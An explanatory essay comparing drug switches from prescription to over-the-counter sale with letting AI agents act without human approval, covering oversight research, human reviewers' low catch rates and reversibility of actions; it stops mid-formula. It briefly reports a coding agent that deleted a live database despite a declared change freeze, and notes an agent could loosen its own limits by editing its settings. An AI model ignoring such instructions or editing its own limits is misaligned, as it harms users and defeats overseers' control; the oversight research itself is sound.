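# Lessons from over-the-counter drug switching for granting AI systems authority to act

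## Prescription rules for medicines and approval rules for AI agents

Many medicines are prescription-only, meaning that a pharmacy may supply them only after a doctor or other licensed professional has authorised them for the patient. Anyone may buy an over-the-counter, or nonprescription, medicine. Regulators sometimes move a medicine, or some of its uses, from prescription to over-the-counter sale, a change known as a switch. A switch removes the gatekeeper, the professional whose approval was required, and regulators have developed ways to test whether buyers can manage without one.

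An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending messages, buying goods or changing files, to complete a task. In many products, a person must approve some of these actions first. When a developer drops the approval step for a type of action, the agent gains authority to act, which is permission to take that type of action without a human approving each instance. This resembles switching a medicine from prescription to over-the-counter sale. How far the resemblance goes, and whether the kinds of evidence medicine regulators use would be useful for agents, depends on the details of both systems.

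### The 1951 law

The United States had no firm line between prescription and over-the-counter medicines until the middle of the twentieth century. Manufacturers decided whether a drug needed medical supervision, and people could buy almost anything over the counter, according to the North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Carl Durham, Champion of Pharmaceutical Reform* (2016). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the federal drug regulator, met the problem well before Congress addressed it. *Part III*, a chapter of the FDA's own history, recounts that within two months of the passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the agency's staff began to identify drugs that no label could make safe for patients to use by themselves, including the sulfa drugs, an early class of antibacterials. The FDA, the industry and health practitioners then argued over where to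 draw the line.

The Durham-Humphrey Amendment, which President Truman signed on 26 October 1951, ended that argument. Under its test, now in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, a drug needs a prescription when it "is not safe for use except under the supervision of" a licensed practitioner because of its toxicity or other potential for harm, its method of use, or the "collateral measures" its use requires. Those measures would include the blood tests that must accompany some drugs.

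On a strict reading, the law requires a prescription when a drug is safe only under supervision, not simply because it is toxic. The case for requiring a prescriber therefore depends on what the prescriber adds to the drug's safety.

The same statute allows a switch by letting the government lift the prescription requirement when public health does not need it. FDA's *Prescription-to-Nonprescription (Rx-to-OTC) Switches* adds that the drug must be safe and effective when people treat themselves as the proposed label directs. The company that wants the switch has to supply the data, although in principle it is the prescription requirement that needs justifying. Duke-Margolis' *Increasing Access to Nonprescription Drugs Transcript*, the record of a 2026 meeting the health policy institute ran with the FDA, includes an agency overview that describes nonprescription status as the American default,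 with prescription status only for drugs that need it. In practice, the agency cannot simply declare a drug nonprescription, and a medicine that starts as prescription-only stays that way until somebody pays for the studies.

### What over-the-counter status requires

*What criteria must drugs meet to be sold over the counter?*, a 2020 FDA column for paediatricians, summarises the agency's criteria. People must be able to use the drug properly for conditions they diagnose themselves, they must not need a practitioner, and the potential for misuse and abuse must be low. The fuller list in the Duke-Margolis transcript starts with a good safety margin, the distance between the dose that works and the dose that does serious harm. With a wide margin, someone who takes two tablets instead of one is not seriously harmed. The buyer must also be able to recognise, treat and manage the condition, which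 is why most nonprescription drugs are for minor symptoms or for illnesses that go away on their own.

Without a professional to advise them, people must be able to use the label to recognise the condition, choose the right product, use it correctly, and know when to stop or see a doctor. The label has to fit all this on a small panel, for a public whose average reading level is between the fifth and eighth grades in American schools. Companies therefore often have to run studies on ordinary people, including self-selection studies, which test whether people who have read a label correctly decide if the medicine suits them. FDA's *Nonprescription Drug Product With an Additional Condition for Nonprescription Use* (2024), a rule in force since 2025, allows a company to propose an extra step, such as a compulsory questionnaire, where a label is not enough.

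Only one of these criteria, the safety margin, is mainly a fact about the drug. The rest depend on who buys it, what they know and what they are treating. The same drug can therefore be sold over the counter for some uses and stay on prescription for others, which the FDA calls a partial switch. This dependence on the buyer and the condition also explains why switches have become harder. The FDA acknowledged in its overview at the Duke-Margolis meeting that the easy candidates have already been switched, and that few of the remaining prescription drugs meet every criterion.

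Some countries have a class of medicines between general sale and prescription-only. *Medicines*, a guidance page on reclassification from the United Kingdom's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), describes three categories. Supermarkets and corner shops may sell "general sales list" medicines, such as small packs of painkillers. Only a pharmacy with a pharmacist present may sell "pharmacy" medicines, which include emergency contraception and larger packs of ibuprofen, and its staff may ask questions to check that the product is appropriate. The third category is prescription-only medicines.

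The British criteria for keeping a medicine on prescription address incorrect use more explicitly than the American statute does. One criterion covers medicines that are dangerous without supervision even when the patient uses them correctly, and another covers medicines that are frequently used incorrectly in ways that could endanger health. New medicines usually start on prescription and may become available without one after they have been used enough to provide sufficient safety data (MHRA, 2025).

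The United States has no pharmacist-supplied class of medicines, though people have proposed one for decades. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the idea in 1995, and its report *Pharmacist-Controlled Nonprescription Drugs* found little evidence in favour. By the time of GAO's *Nonprescription Drugs* (2009), the FDA had held a public meeting on the subject and many other countries had such a class. The pharmacist's role is of some interest for AI agents because it shows that removing the prescriber can still leave a check in place, in this case a few questions at a counter, which is much lighter than a medical consultation. The nearest equivalent for an agent might be an automated reviewer, which is software that approves or blocks a proposed action in place of a human.

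### What AI agents may do, and who approves it

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and takes actions in an environment. Under this definition, actions include fetching information from a website and clicking a button on the user's behalf.

By late 2026 such systems had become consumer products. OpenAI launched its Dots on 29 September. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Reynar's *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (2026), an essay on a software vendor's blog that quotes OpenAI's launch page. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, making travel arrangements and debugging computer systems among the tasks OpenAI says they can handle. On 2 December OpenAI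 opened Dots to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan, as Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up*, and dots can now sign in to websites with passwords the user has stored. Meta has a competing agent, Muse, and TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) presented the September launch as a challenge to it.

Whether a dot must ask before acting depends on the action. While its user is busy elsewhere, it looks through the connected apps for ways to help, using read-only tools. It needs the user's approval to make purchases through Wallet, ChatGPT's payment feature. Reynar repeats a story from OpenAI's launch page about an early tester who had forgotten to invoice a publication. His dot noticed and prepared the invoice unprompted, then sent it after he approved.

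Approval rules for AI agents generally range from strict to loose. Under the strictest, the agent asks before every action. Under a looser rule, it asks only before some actions. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for an earlier product, describes user confirmations for high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. Under the loosest rule, the agent acts and reports afterwards.

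Feng and colleagues divide the same range more finely, into five roles for the user, and illustrate each with a request for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. An operator plans and does the research while the agent suggests search terms, and nothing the agent proposes happens without the operator's approval. A collaborator shares the work with the agent and can take over its part at any moment. A consultant leaves the planning and execution to the agent, which asks for preferences and direction. The agent contacts an approver only when it is stuck, needs a password or needs sign-off on something consequential. An observer gets the finished report, a log of what the agent did, and an emergency off-switch.

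The "approver" arrangement is the second loosest, though its name can make it sound like the strictest, because the agent decides on its own everything that doesn't need approval. A rule that the agent must ask every time belongs at the operator end of the scale.

### Capability and permission

This scale measures autonomy, which Feng and colleagues treat as a decision developers make, separate from the agent's capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator might run unsupervised in the background all day, while a far more capable agent with many tools stops to consult its user.

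Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, turn the distinction into a procedure for their employer, ExxonMobil. They compare agents to employees, who may be able to do a task but still need approval first. Reviewers first rate what the agent can do on a five-level scale, and this rating caps the autonomy it can be given. They then choose how much autonomy to allow within that cap, based on the possible impact, who is accountable, and whether anyone can undo the action. In the paper's example, a coding agent's changes to a source-control repository are reversible, but an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process are not. At the lowest level, the agent may act only when a human calls on it for a single bounded task. If even that is too risky, the application needs a redesign. Zheng, Dong and colleagues expect most real applications to stay within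 the lowest three levels, the highest of which still has a human supervising.

This is a sensible way to organise a decision, but the most important step is a box in the flowchart labelled "Is the risk acceptable?", and the paper leaves that question to the company's existing risk questionnaire. A drug regulator would want studies at this step.

Medicines show the same gap between what a thing can do and what the rules allow. A pharmacy may sell more ibuprofen at a time than a supermarket, though the drug is the same. The MHRA notes that a medicine may be available for a few conditions on general sale, for more in a pharmacy, and for more again on prescription. The rules permit a particular use of a medicine, at a particular dose and pack size. It would likewise make little sense to ask whether an AI agent is safe to leave alone in general, rather than for a type of action in a particular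 setting.

It is less clear who should decide which actions need approval. Feng and colleagues propose "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would set the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The developer would have to renew the certificate if the agent's tools or environment changed. To find an agent's level, they suggest running it on a set of tasks with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until it passes. This measures the least help the agent needs to succeed. A regulator considering a switch would also want to know what happens in the cases that go wrong, and a pass rate reveals little about them. Meanwhile, developers of consumer agents largely choose which actions need approval, much as American drug manufacturers chose which drugs needed a prescription before 1951.

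### Where the comparison fits and where it slips

| Medicines | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Medicine, at a given dose and for a given use | Type of action, in a given setting |
| Label | Disclosure: what the user learns about the action and its risks |
| Buyer | User |
| Prescriber | Reviewer: the human who approves or refuses the action |

The last two rows refer to different people in medicine but often to the same person in consumer AI. A prescriber has a licence, years of training and some distance from the patient's wishes. The person who approves a dot's purchase is usually the person who wanted it. A company may have a separate reviewer, perhaps with expertise, but the user of a personal agent fills both roles, like a patient writing their own prescriptions.

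The more serious mismatch is that a drug switch moves a decision from a professional to the user, while granting an AI system authority to act moves it from a person to the product itself. When the FDA switches a painkiller to over-the-counter sale, the person with the headache, instead of a doctor, decides whether to take it today. If OpenAI let dots send invoices unasked, the dot, instead of the freelancer, would decide whether to send a particular invoice, for that amount, to the client now.

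Drug regulators study buyers, because buyers will make the choice. The equivalent study for an agent would test whether the agent itself acts in the cases that suit it and hands the others to a human (escalation). Even a rule that requires approval only for consequential actions relies on the agent's judgement, since something has to separate consequential actions from trivial ones. Feng and colleagues list doing that reliably as an open problem.

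The user of an AI agent keeps part of the buyer's choice. The approver described by Feng and colleagues can specify, before the work starts, which actions will need approval, which is roughly like a shopper reading a packet. But the shopper is also present for every dose. The FDA's criteria depend on this, since they require the label to tell people when to stop. A freelancer whose agent sends invoices without asking may learn of a wrong one only when the client replies.

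## What prescribers and human approvers add to safety

Removing a gatekeeper reduces safety only by as much as the gatekeeper was adding. That amount could be large or close to nothing, and it is hard to measure because no government is likely to let researchers sell antibiotics without prescriptions to half the population and compare the results. The economist Peltzman (1987), in *The Health Effects of Mandatory Prescriptions*, instead made use of the fact that many countries do not enforce their prescription laws. In a summary for general readers, *By Prescription Only ... or Occasionally?*, he recalls drugstores in Santiago, Chile, whose windows advertised well-known American prescription drugs as sale-of-the-week items.

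### Countries that do not enforce prescriptions

Peltzman asked people and organisations familiar with the drug trade whether pharmacies in each country actually required prescriptions. He then compared death rates between 1970 and 1980 in middle-income countries, where practice varied. Nine places enforced the rules, including Argentina, Spain and Japan, while thirteen did not, including Chile, Mexico, Greece and Thailand.

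After adjusting for income and some other differences, Peltzman found no statistically significant difference in infectious disease deaths between countries where pharmacies insist on a prescription and countries where they don't. If prescribers stop people from misusing antibiotics, fewer people should die of infections in the countries that enforce prescriptions. Those countries had only a quarter as many of these deaths before the adjustment, but they were also richer.

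Peltzman used poisoning deaths to measure drug abuse and misuse, and they were about equal in the two groups. But poisoning tends to increase with poverty, so the richer, enforcing group should have had fewer of these deaths. Because it did not, Peltzman inferred that enforcement was adding deaths, and he estimated that it raised poisoning mortality by 50 to 100 percent.

He thinks this is because people who treat themselves tend to avoid strong drugs they know little about. When the law requires them to see a doctor, they get a stronger drug. The doctor's advice makes that drug safer, but not necessarily safer than the milder remedy they would have bought on their own. The consumption figures fit this account. Total drug use did not depend on enforcement, but enforcement raised the use of prescription-type drugs by more than half, other things being equal.

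The explanation may well be right, but the estimate is very uncertain. Peltzman called the evidence crude and tentative. The whole increase in poisonings comes from the income adjustment, and with 22 places in the comparison, a modest error in that adjustment could greatly shrink the increase. Countries also choose whether to enforce their laws, perhaps for reasons connected with their health problems. And death counts leave out most of what a prescriber might achieve, such as relieving pain or preventing a disability. The study is better evidence against a large protective effect than for a harmful one. If enforcement prevented many poisoning deaths, something else must have raised deaths in the richer group.

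According to Peltzman, about a third of American drug purchases in 1938 already involved a doctor's prescription, though the law did not yet require one, and accidental poisoning deaths had fallen by about two-thirds over the previous four decades. Some people will still ask for advice when a check is no longer compulsory, so the safety at stake in a switch is smaller than the whole value of seeing a doctor.

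### The argument over the default

Some bioethicists think prescription requirements should have to be justified, whatever the death rates show. In 2020 Madison Kilbride, Steven Joffe and Holly Fernandez Lynch proposed that drugs should be available over the counter by default. The Hastings Center's *Press Release HCR Nov-Dec 2020* (2020) lists oral contraceptives, HIV-prevention medicines and statins, which lower cholesterol, among the drugs they had in mind. They argue that competent adults may decide what risks to take with their own bodies. *Third Parties* (2020), an editorial in the same issue of the centre's journal, summarises the two exceptions they allow as special concerns about harm to other people and about patients' ability to decide for themselves. Antibiotics are an obvious candidate for the first exception, since careless use breeds resistant bacteria that infect others.

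The philosopher Jessica Flanigan goes further and would abolish compulsory prescriptions. Roberts (2020), in *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, sets out her central example. Frida's doctor recommends insulin for her diabetes, but she has the right to refuse it and try diet and exercise. Karl's doctor recommends diet and exercise, but Karl knows he won't keep it up and would prefer insulin, which he cannot have. Flanigan sees no moral difference between the two cases. Doctors know more about health, but patients know better how much health matters to them compared with everything else in their lives.

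Her proposal does include safeguards. Agencies such as the FDA would test and certify drugs instead of banning them, and manufacturers would be liable for known risks they failed to disclose. Pharmacists would keep dangerous drugs behind the counter and refuse them to people who lacked the capacity to decide. Roberts is sympathetic but points out that people may not read a published warning. He imagines a hiker who steps onto an unsafe bridge because he has never visited the website that lists such bridges.

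Eyal, in *Reconciling informed consent with prescription drug requirements*, defends those requirements against Flanigan. He argues that informed consent has never ruled out all coercion. It forbids forcing someone into a risky study, but it allows the authorities to keep people out of a pointless risky one. Most liberal defenders of informed consent also accept compulsory seat belts. Eyal also disputes Flanigan's claim that free access would leave people healthier on balance. That claim relies partly on Peltzman, whose data from 22 places are weak evidence for it.

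Pharmacy experts defend prescribers on more practical grounds. Scientific American's *What if most medications were sold over the counter?* quotes Paul Beninger, a retired professor of public health, on drugs with a very narrow safety margin, which require someone to adjust the dose carefully and watch the patient. For these drugs, the prescriber's contribution is specific, and we can say what would go wrong without it.

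For AI agents, the right to take one's own risks belongs to the user who wants to delegate. That right covers letting an agent reorganise the user's own files. It covers much less when the agent sends invoices or emails, because a mistake can then harm someone else, and Kilbride, Joffe and Fernandez Lynch make an exception for harm to others.

### Why new drugs start on prescription

On paper, nonprescription status is already the American default, so the reformers are asking for something the rules already favor. In practice, a drug's status depends on how it reaches the market. Sadej's *Rx vs. OTC (Part One)* describes two routes. Most over-the-counter products, such as antacids and sunscreens, contain ingredients that the FDA has accepted in advance for particular uses. A new drug falls outside those rules, so its maker must file a separate application, and the FDA almost always approves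 the drug for prescription use first. This is understandable, because the trials behind the application normally take place under medical supervision and can't show how people would manage alone.

Companies often have little reason to pay for a switch afterwards. They may earn higher margins on prescription products, and wider sales may expose them to more lawsuits, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Pros and cons of FDA's push for nonprescription drugs*. The FDA has historically approved only a few switches a year. A switch can also hurt patients because it typically ends insurance coverage, as Bloomberg Government's *FDA Push for Nonprescription Drugs Risks Cost Shift to Consumers* (2026) reported. Kilbride, Joffe and Fernandez Lynch (2022) accept that a new default would have to address insurance, and do not expect it to bring a large number of new products to drugstores.

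A drug's prescription status is poor evidence of how much a prescriber adds to its safety. Some drugs need a doctor's monitoring, but others are still on prescription because no company expected to profit from switching them to over-the-counter sale.

In early 2026 the FDA's commissioner, Martin Makary, said that "everything should be over the counter" unless a drug was unsafe, addictive or in need of monitoring. Gina Moore, a pharmacy law expert, told Scientific American that the exception for unsafe drugs was hard to apply. Her objection is fair, because the difficulty is deciding which drugs are safe to take without a doctor. Makary resigned in May. Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that by 1 December the government had named the second acting commissioner since his resignation.

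### How often users approve

No statute requires approval steps in AI products, but these steps do leave logs. Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. By default, it asked for approval before every file change and every shell command (an instruction to the computer's operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026).

Users approved 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The August article also reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented before starting work. Anthropic interprets the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans but click through prompts. That is plausible, but people may also reject a plan because they want the work done differently,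 and a single command gives them less to disagree with.

Many users had removed the approval step altogether. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the permission checks. For these users, the approval requirement had little effect in practice, which was roughly the situation with prescription laws in Santiago.

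### What an approval rate of 93 percent leaves open

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 proposed actions and approves 93 of them. Very different reviewers could produce that figure.

| Reviewer | Harmful actions proposed | Harmful actions refused | Harmless actions refused | Harmful actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches everything | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses the wrong ones | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
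| Has nothing to catch | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Catches about a third | 20 | 7 | 0 | 13 |

All four refuse seven actions. In general, the refusal rate depends on three unknowns:

refusal rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

Here b is the share of proposed actions that are harmful, c is the share of harmful actions the reviewer refuses (the catch rate), and f is the share of harmless actions the reviewer refuses. The total of 7 percent does not determine any of the three. A high approval rate might mean that the reviewer is not paying attention, or that the agent rarely proposes anything harmful.

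To measure the catch rate (c), researchers need cases where they already know the right answer. They can plant harmful actions among the real ones and count how many the reviewer stops. An expert can also re-examine a random sample of approved actions, which helps to estimate how often the agent proposes something harmful (b). Severity matters too, because a reviewer who stops an agent from overwriting ten scratch files but lets it delete a customer database has not done well. The harm a reviewer prevents is roughly b × c multiplied by the average harm of the actions they catch. Researchers have to weigh that benefit against the reviewer's time and the useful work the reviewer blocks. The same calculation would apply to physicians who check an AI system's prescription renewals.

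### Catch rates in experiments

For its August article, Anthropic measured the catch rate for dangerous commands by hiring 1,053 testers, through a research vendor, to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused.

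If 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, a reviewer who catches 13.6 percent of them lets about 86 through, so removing that reviewer raises the number that get through by about a sixth. A reviewer who catches 90 percent lets ten through, and removing that one raises the number tenfold, yet both reviewers could approve 93 percent of all actions.

Testers also caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, refusing about 17 percent early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so these figures compare testers who saw it early with others who saw it late. One would expect a decline, because when nearly every prompt is harmless, people learn to approve without reading.

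These figures come from a company explaining why it was replacing manual approval with an automated reviewer, which blocked far more of the same commands. The testers were also not working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. A developer guarding a live database would probably do better than 13.6 percent, but the true figure for ordinary users is unlikely to be anywhere near 90 percent.

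People who are clearly trying to catch errors also miss many of them. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied checks did not reveal. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects, or 39 percent.

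In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked more than the compulsory minimum, so laziness does not explain the result, but they often did the wrong kind of checking. In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they looked at the evidence and missed the problem.

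After 79 percent of the misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five, so a company can't find its weak reviewers by asking them how confident they feel. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57 percent, though there were only six and seven people in those groups. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

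Some tasks contained an obvious failure, and seeing one seemed to make people more alert for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came immediately afterwards, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The size of the drop is very uncertain because the second group had only six people. In an earlier round of interviews, one regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," which is consistent with the drop.

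Human catch rates ranged from 8 to 75 percent across individual tasks, so no single figure describes them. Success rose from 28 percent in the first half of the session to 51 percent in the second, after participants had seen their earlier results. Practice may explain some of that rise, but telling reviewers what they missed still looks easy to try.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of how people check an agent's record of its steps. With the existing display, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

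The most favourable result for human supervision comes from *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of web pages designed to manipulate people into choices they would not otherwise make. Supervising an agent made participants less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. They avoided it mostly by being cautious, often stopping the task when the agent did something unexpected. This catches more manipulation but can also stop useful work. Eight participants said they switched between the agent's written plan and its live actions, and often missed actions as a result.

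*Looks Fine to Me* tested people on finished code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing output cannot reliably catch agents' errors, and that people should supervise while the agent works. But few users want to do this. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It* (2026) varied how closely they watched agents depending on risk, complexity, trust and time pressure. One complained that following an agent too closely turns the user into "more of a maintainer of AI".

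### A reviewer who did not know the rules

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a warning letter dated 2 April, went to a Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that had used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records without adequately reviewing the documents. It was the agency's fourth warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The factory also had insects and filth in it.

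Inspectors found that the company had never validated its manufacturing process, which the law requires before drugs are distributed. The owner replied that she had not known about the requirement because the AI agent "never told" her. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, the FDA wants an authorised member of the company's quality unit to review and clear whatever the agents produce.

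More diligence alone might not have saved Purolea, because the owner could have read every page the agents wrote without noticing that a step she had never heard of was missing. That is why it makes sense for the FDA to demand an authorised person from the quality unit, and for prescribers to be licensed. But authorisation is only a proxy for the ability to catch errors, and in its letter the FDA does not ask the company to measure that ability.

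Even an expert can judge only what the agent passes on. Drapeau (2026), in *Pharma's Next AI Problem Is Authority*, imagines an agent that searches ten years of a factory's quality records and returns five relevant incidents. A competent reviewer could assess all five correctly and never learn of a sixth, more serious one that the agent left out. Testing for this would require withholding a relevant incident from the agent's report and seeing whether the reviewer looks for it, since planting errors in the report would not test how reviewers handle omissions.

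## How much harm misuse can do

A reviewer who misses most errors is a serious problem only if the errors can do serious harm. For medicines, toxicologists can estimate much of that harm from the dose. AI actions have no equivalent of a dose, so developers have to estimate the harm from other facts, such as whether anyone can undo an action and how often the agent can repeat it before somebody notices.

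### The therapeutic index

Toxicologists usually express a drug's safety margin as its therapeutic index:

therapeutic index = TD50 / ED50

ED50 is the dose that works in half of the people who take the drug, and TD50 is the dose that is toxic to half of them. A drug with an ED50 of 100 mg and a TD50 of 1,000 mg has a therapeutic index of 10.

The index compares two medians, so it reveals little about unusually sensitive people. Two drugs can both have an index of 10 even though one poisons a few people at ordinary doses. A stricter ratio divides the dose toxic to 1 percent of people by the dose that works in 99 percent. Both ratios cover only the mistake of taking too much.

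For a medicine to be sold without a prescription, the European Commission's *Guideline on Changing the Classification for the Supply of a Medicinal Product* (2006) says the danger must be small even when patients take it for the wrong condition, keep taking it for too long or ignore the warnings. Interactions matter because a second drug can make a normal dose dangerous. Long use matters partly because relieving a symptom can hide the disease causing it. Someone who treats their own stomach pain for months may put off seeing a doctor who would have found an ulcer. The Commission also considers deliberate abuse, such as taking a medicine to increase the effects of alcohol.

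A drug with an excellent therapeutic index could fail any of these tests. The European Commission also warns that patients may think a medicine is less dangerous once they can buy it without a prescription, so its record under prescription may make it look safer than it would be over the counter. European law still lets regulators allow nonprescription sale of a medicine that fails one of the tests if a lower maximum dose, a smaller pack or some other restriction makes it acceptable.

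### Paracetamol

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, has a small margin for a drug that people can buy at a petrol station. FDA's *Acetaminophen*, a page for consumers, gives 4,000 mg as the most an adult should take in 24 hours, which is eight 500 mg tablets. Severe toxic effects can occur above 10,000 mg, or 20 tablets, according to *National Poison Center Calls Before vs After Availability of High-Dose Acetaminophen*, a Swiss study. Dividing one by the other gives the margin:

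10,000 mg / 4,000 mg = 2.5

Strictly speaking, this ratio is not a therapeutic index, since neither number is a median. The toxic threshold also varies between sources. *Outcomes of patients with acetaminophen-associated toxic hepatitis*, from a poison centre in Taiwan, puts it at 12,000 mg a day, which is 3 times the daily maximum of 4,000 mg. A case report, *Fulminate Hepatic Failure in a 5 Year Old Female*, describes a single dose of 7,500 mg as potentially toxic to an adult. That is 7.5 times the largest recommended single dose, 1,000 mg. Dividing it by the daily maximum instead would give 1.9, but would compare a single dose with a whole day's total. When an agent's spending limit is compared with the amount that would cause harm, both amounts must likewise cover the same period.

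The harm from paracetamol (acetaminophen) rises steeply with overdose because of how the liver processes it. At normal doses, the liver converts 85 to 90 percent of the drug into harmless compounds that leave in the urine, according to *Role of Mitochondrial Iron Uptake in Acetaminophen Hepatotoxicity*. Enzymes turn a small part of the rest into a toxic by-product, which the liver neutralises with glutathione. An overdose exceeds what the liver can convert harmlessly, so more of the by-product forms and the glutathione runs out. Even normal doses can damage the liver in people who drink heavily, are malnourished or already have liver disease, according to *Tramadol/Paracetamol Fixed-Dose Combination for Chronic Pain Management in Family Practice*.

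Many people exceed the limit by accident. Hundreds of products contain paracetamol, and the FDA's 4,000 mg maximum applies to their combined total, so someone who takes headache tablets and a cold remedy has to add up the paracetamol in both. An estimated 6 percent of American adults take more than the maximum because of combination products. Paracetamol is the leading cause of acute liver failure among Americans, and as many as half of those cases are accidental, according to *Role of Mitochondrial Iron Uptake in Acetaminophen Hepatotoxicity*. A limit that covers several products is hard to explain on a label. The FDA heard concerns that its liver warning might make people think damage begins below 4,000 mg, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

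Shops still sell paracetamol freely partly because it is among the safest painkillers at the recommended dose, and the European Commission judges a medicine's safety relative to the alternatives. Ibuprofen and aspirin can cause stomach bleeding. Poisonings are also rare compared with the amount people take. Americans take more than 28 billion doses a year, according to *Public awareness of acetaminophen and risks of drug induced liver injury*, and *Carbon Monoxide as a Potential Therapeutic Agent* reports that about 56,000 patients seek treatment for an overdose or toxicity. That is about one patient for every 500,000 doses, but the ratio is only a rough guide because the two figures come from different sources.

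There is also an antidote, acetylcysteine, which limits the damage. It works best when given early, but the first symptoms are vague and treatment often comes late.

The best reason for selling paracetamol without a prescription is that a prescriber would add little protection. A doctor who prescribes it will not be there days later when the patient buys a cold remedy that also contains it. Familiarity probably helps too, and a company that proposed a new painkiller with a safety margin of 2.5 would struggle to get it switched to over-the-counter sale. Naloxone, which reverses opioid overdoses, is nearly the opposite case because it does very little to someone who has taken no opioids.

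### Whether anyone can undo the action

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that irreversible tasks need stricter limits than reversible ones. It gives the example of an agent writing a bad email, which the user can delete while it is a draft but can only apologise for once the agent has sent it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) divides actions into five classes and suggests how much freedom an agent should have in each.

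| Class | What recovery involves | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | The action changes nothing outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | The agent can restore the earlier state exactly, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further step, such as a full refund, brings an acceptable result at a known cost | Ask, or stay within a pre-approved budget |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
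| R4 | Nobody can recall the action or make up for it | Never act alone |

Of 536 agent tools, 333 were rated R0, mostly because they only read information, and 115 were rated R4. These ratings are much less certain than a drug dose in milligrams. When Sufi re-rated 148 of the tools with an AI system's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 of the other 73 were stricter. The sample contained relatively few R0 tools, which are presumably the easiest to rate, so the match rate for the whole list may be higher. Much of the disagreement was about who could carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might have seen the change.

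An undo command can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file and then a second person edit it, and restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. This erased the second person's work every time. A method that removed only the agent's edit worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs. When they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody else had since added, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start. Mistakes therefore tend to become harder to undo the longer they go unnoticed, because other people build on them.

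Other consequences spread beyond the system where the agent acted. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that cancelling a tool call does not remove data that someone has already copied, and recommends describing an undo by its consequences rather than its command. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back an agent's mistakes, and even fewer offered ways to undo outside effects such as payments.

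The ability to undo an agent's actions can limit the harm they do. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a 2025 accident in which an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database during a declared freeze on changes. The agent could not reverse the deletion, but the data was restored from a snapshot the platform had. The freeze was an instruction, like the dose on a medicine packet, and the agent ignored it. Afterwards, the vendor separated development data from live data automatically, improved its rollback and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

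*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system for running scientific computing jobs. At the system's middle level of autonomy, agents may read freely and edit files in the user's own project folders, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory or submitting a job. The rest of the home directory is restricted because it contains the agent's own settings, and one unreviewed edit to them could loosen every other limit.

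### Size, speed and time to detection

Even when an action can be reversed, someone has to estimate how much damage it could do before anyone starts to reverse it. A shop may accept returns, but sending back 160 parcels would still take a week of tedious work.

*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines size with reversibility for agents that repair computer systems. Each proposed repair gets a score:

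RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

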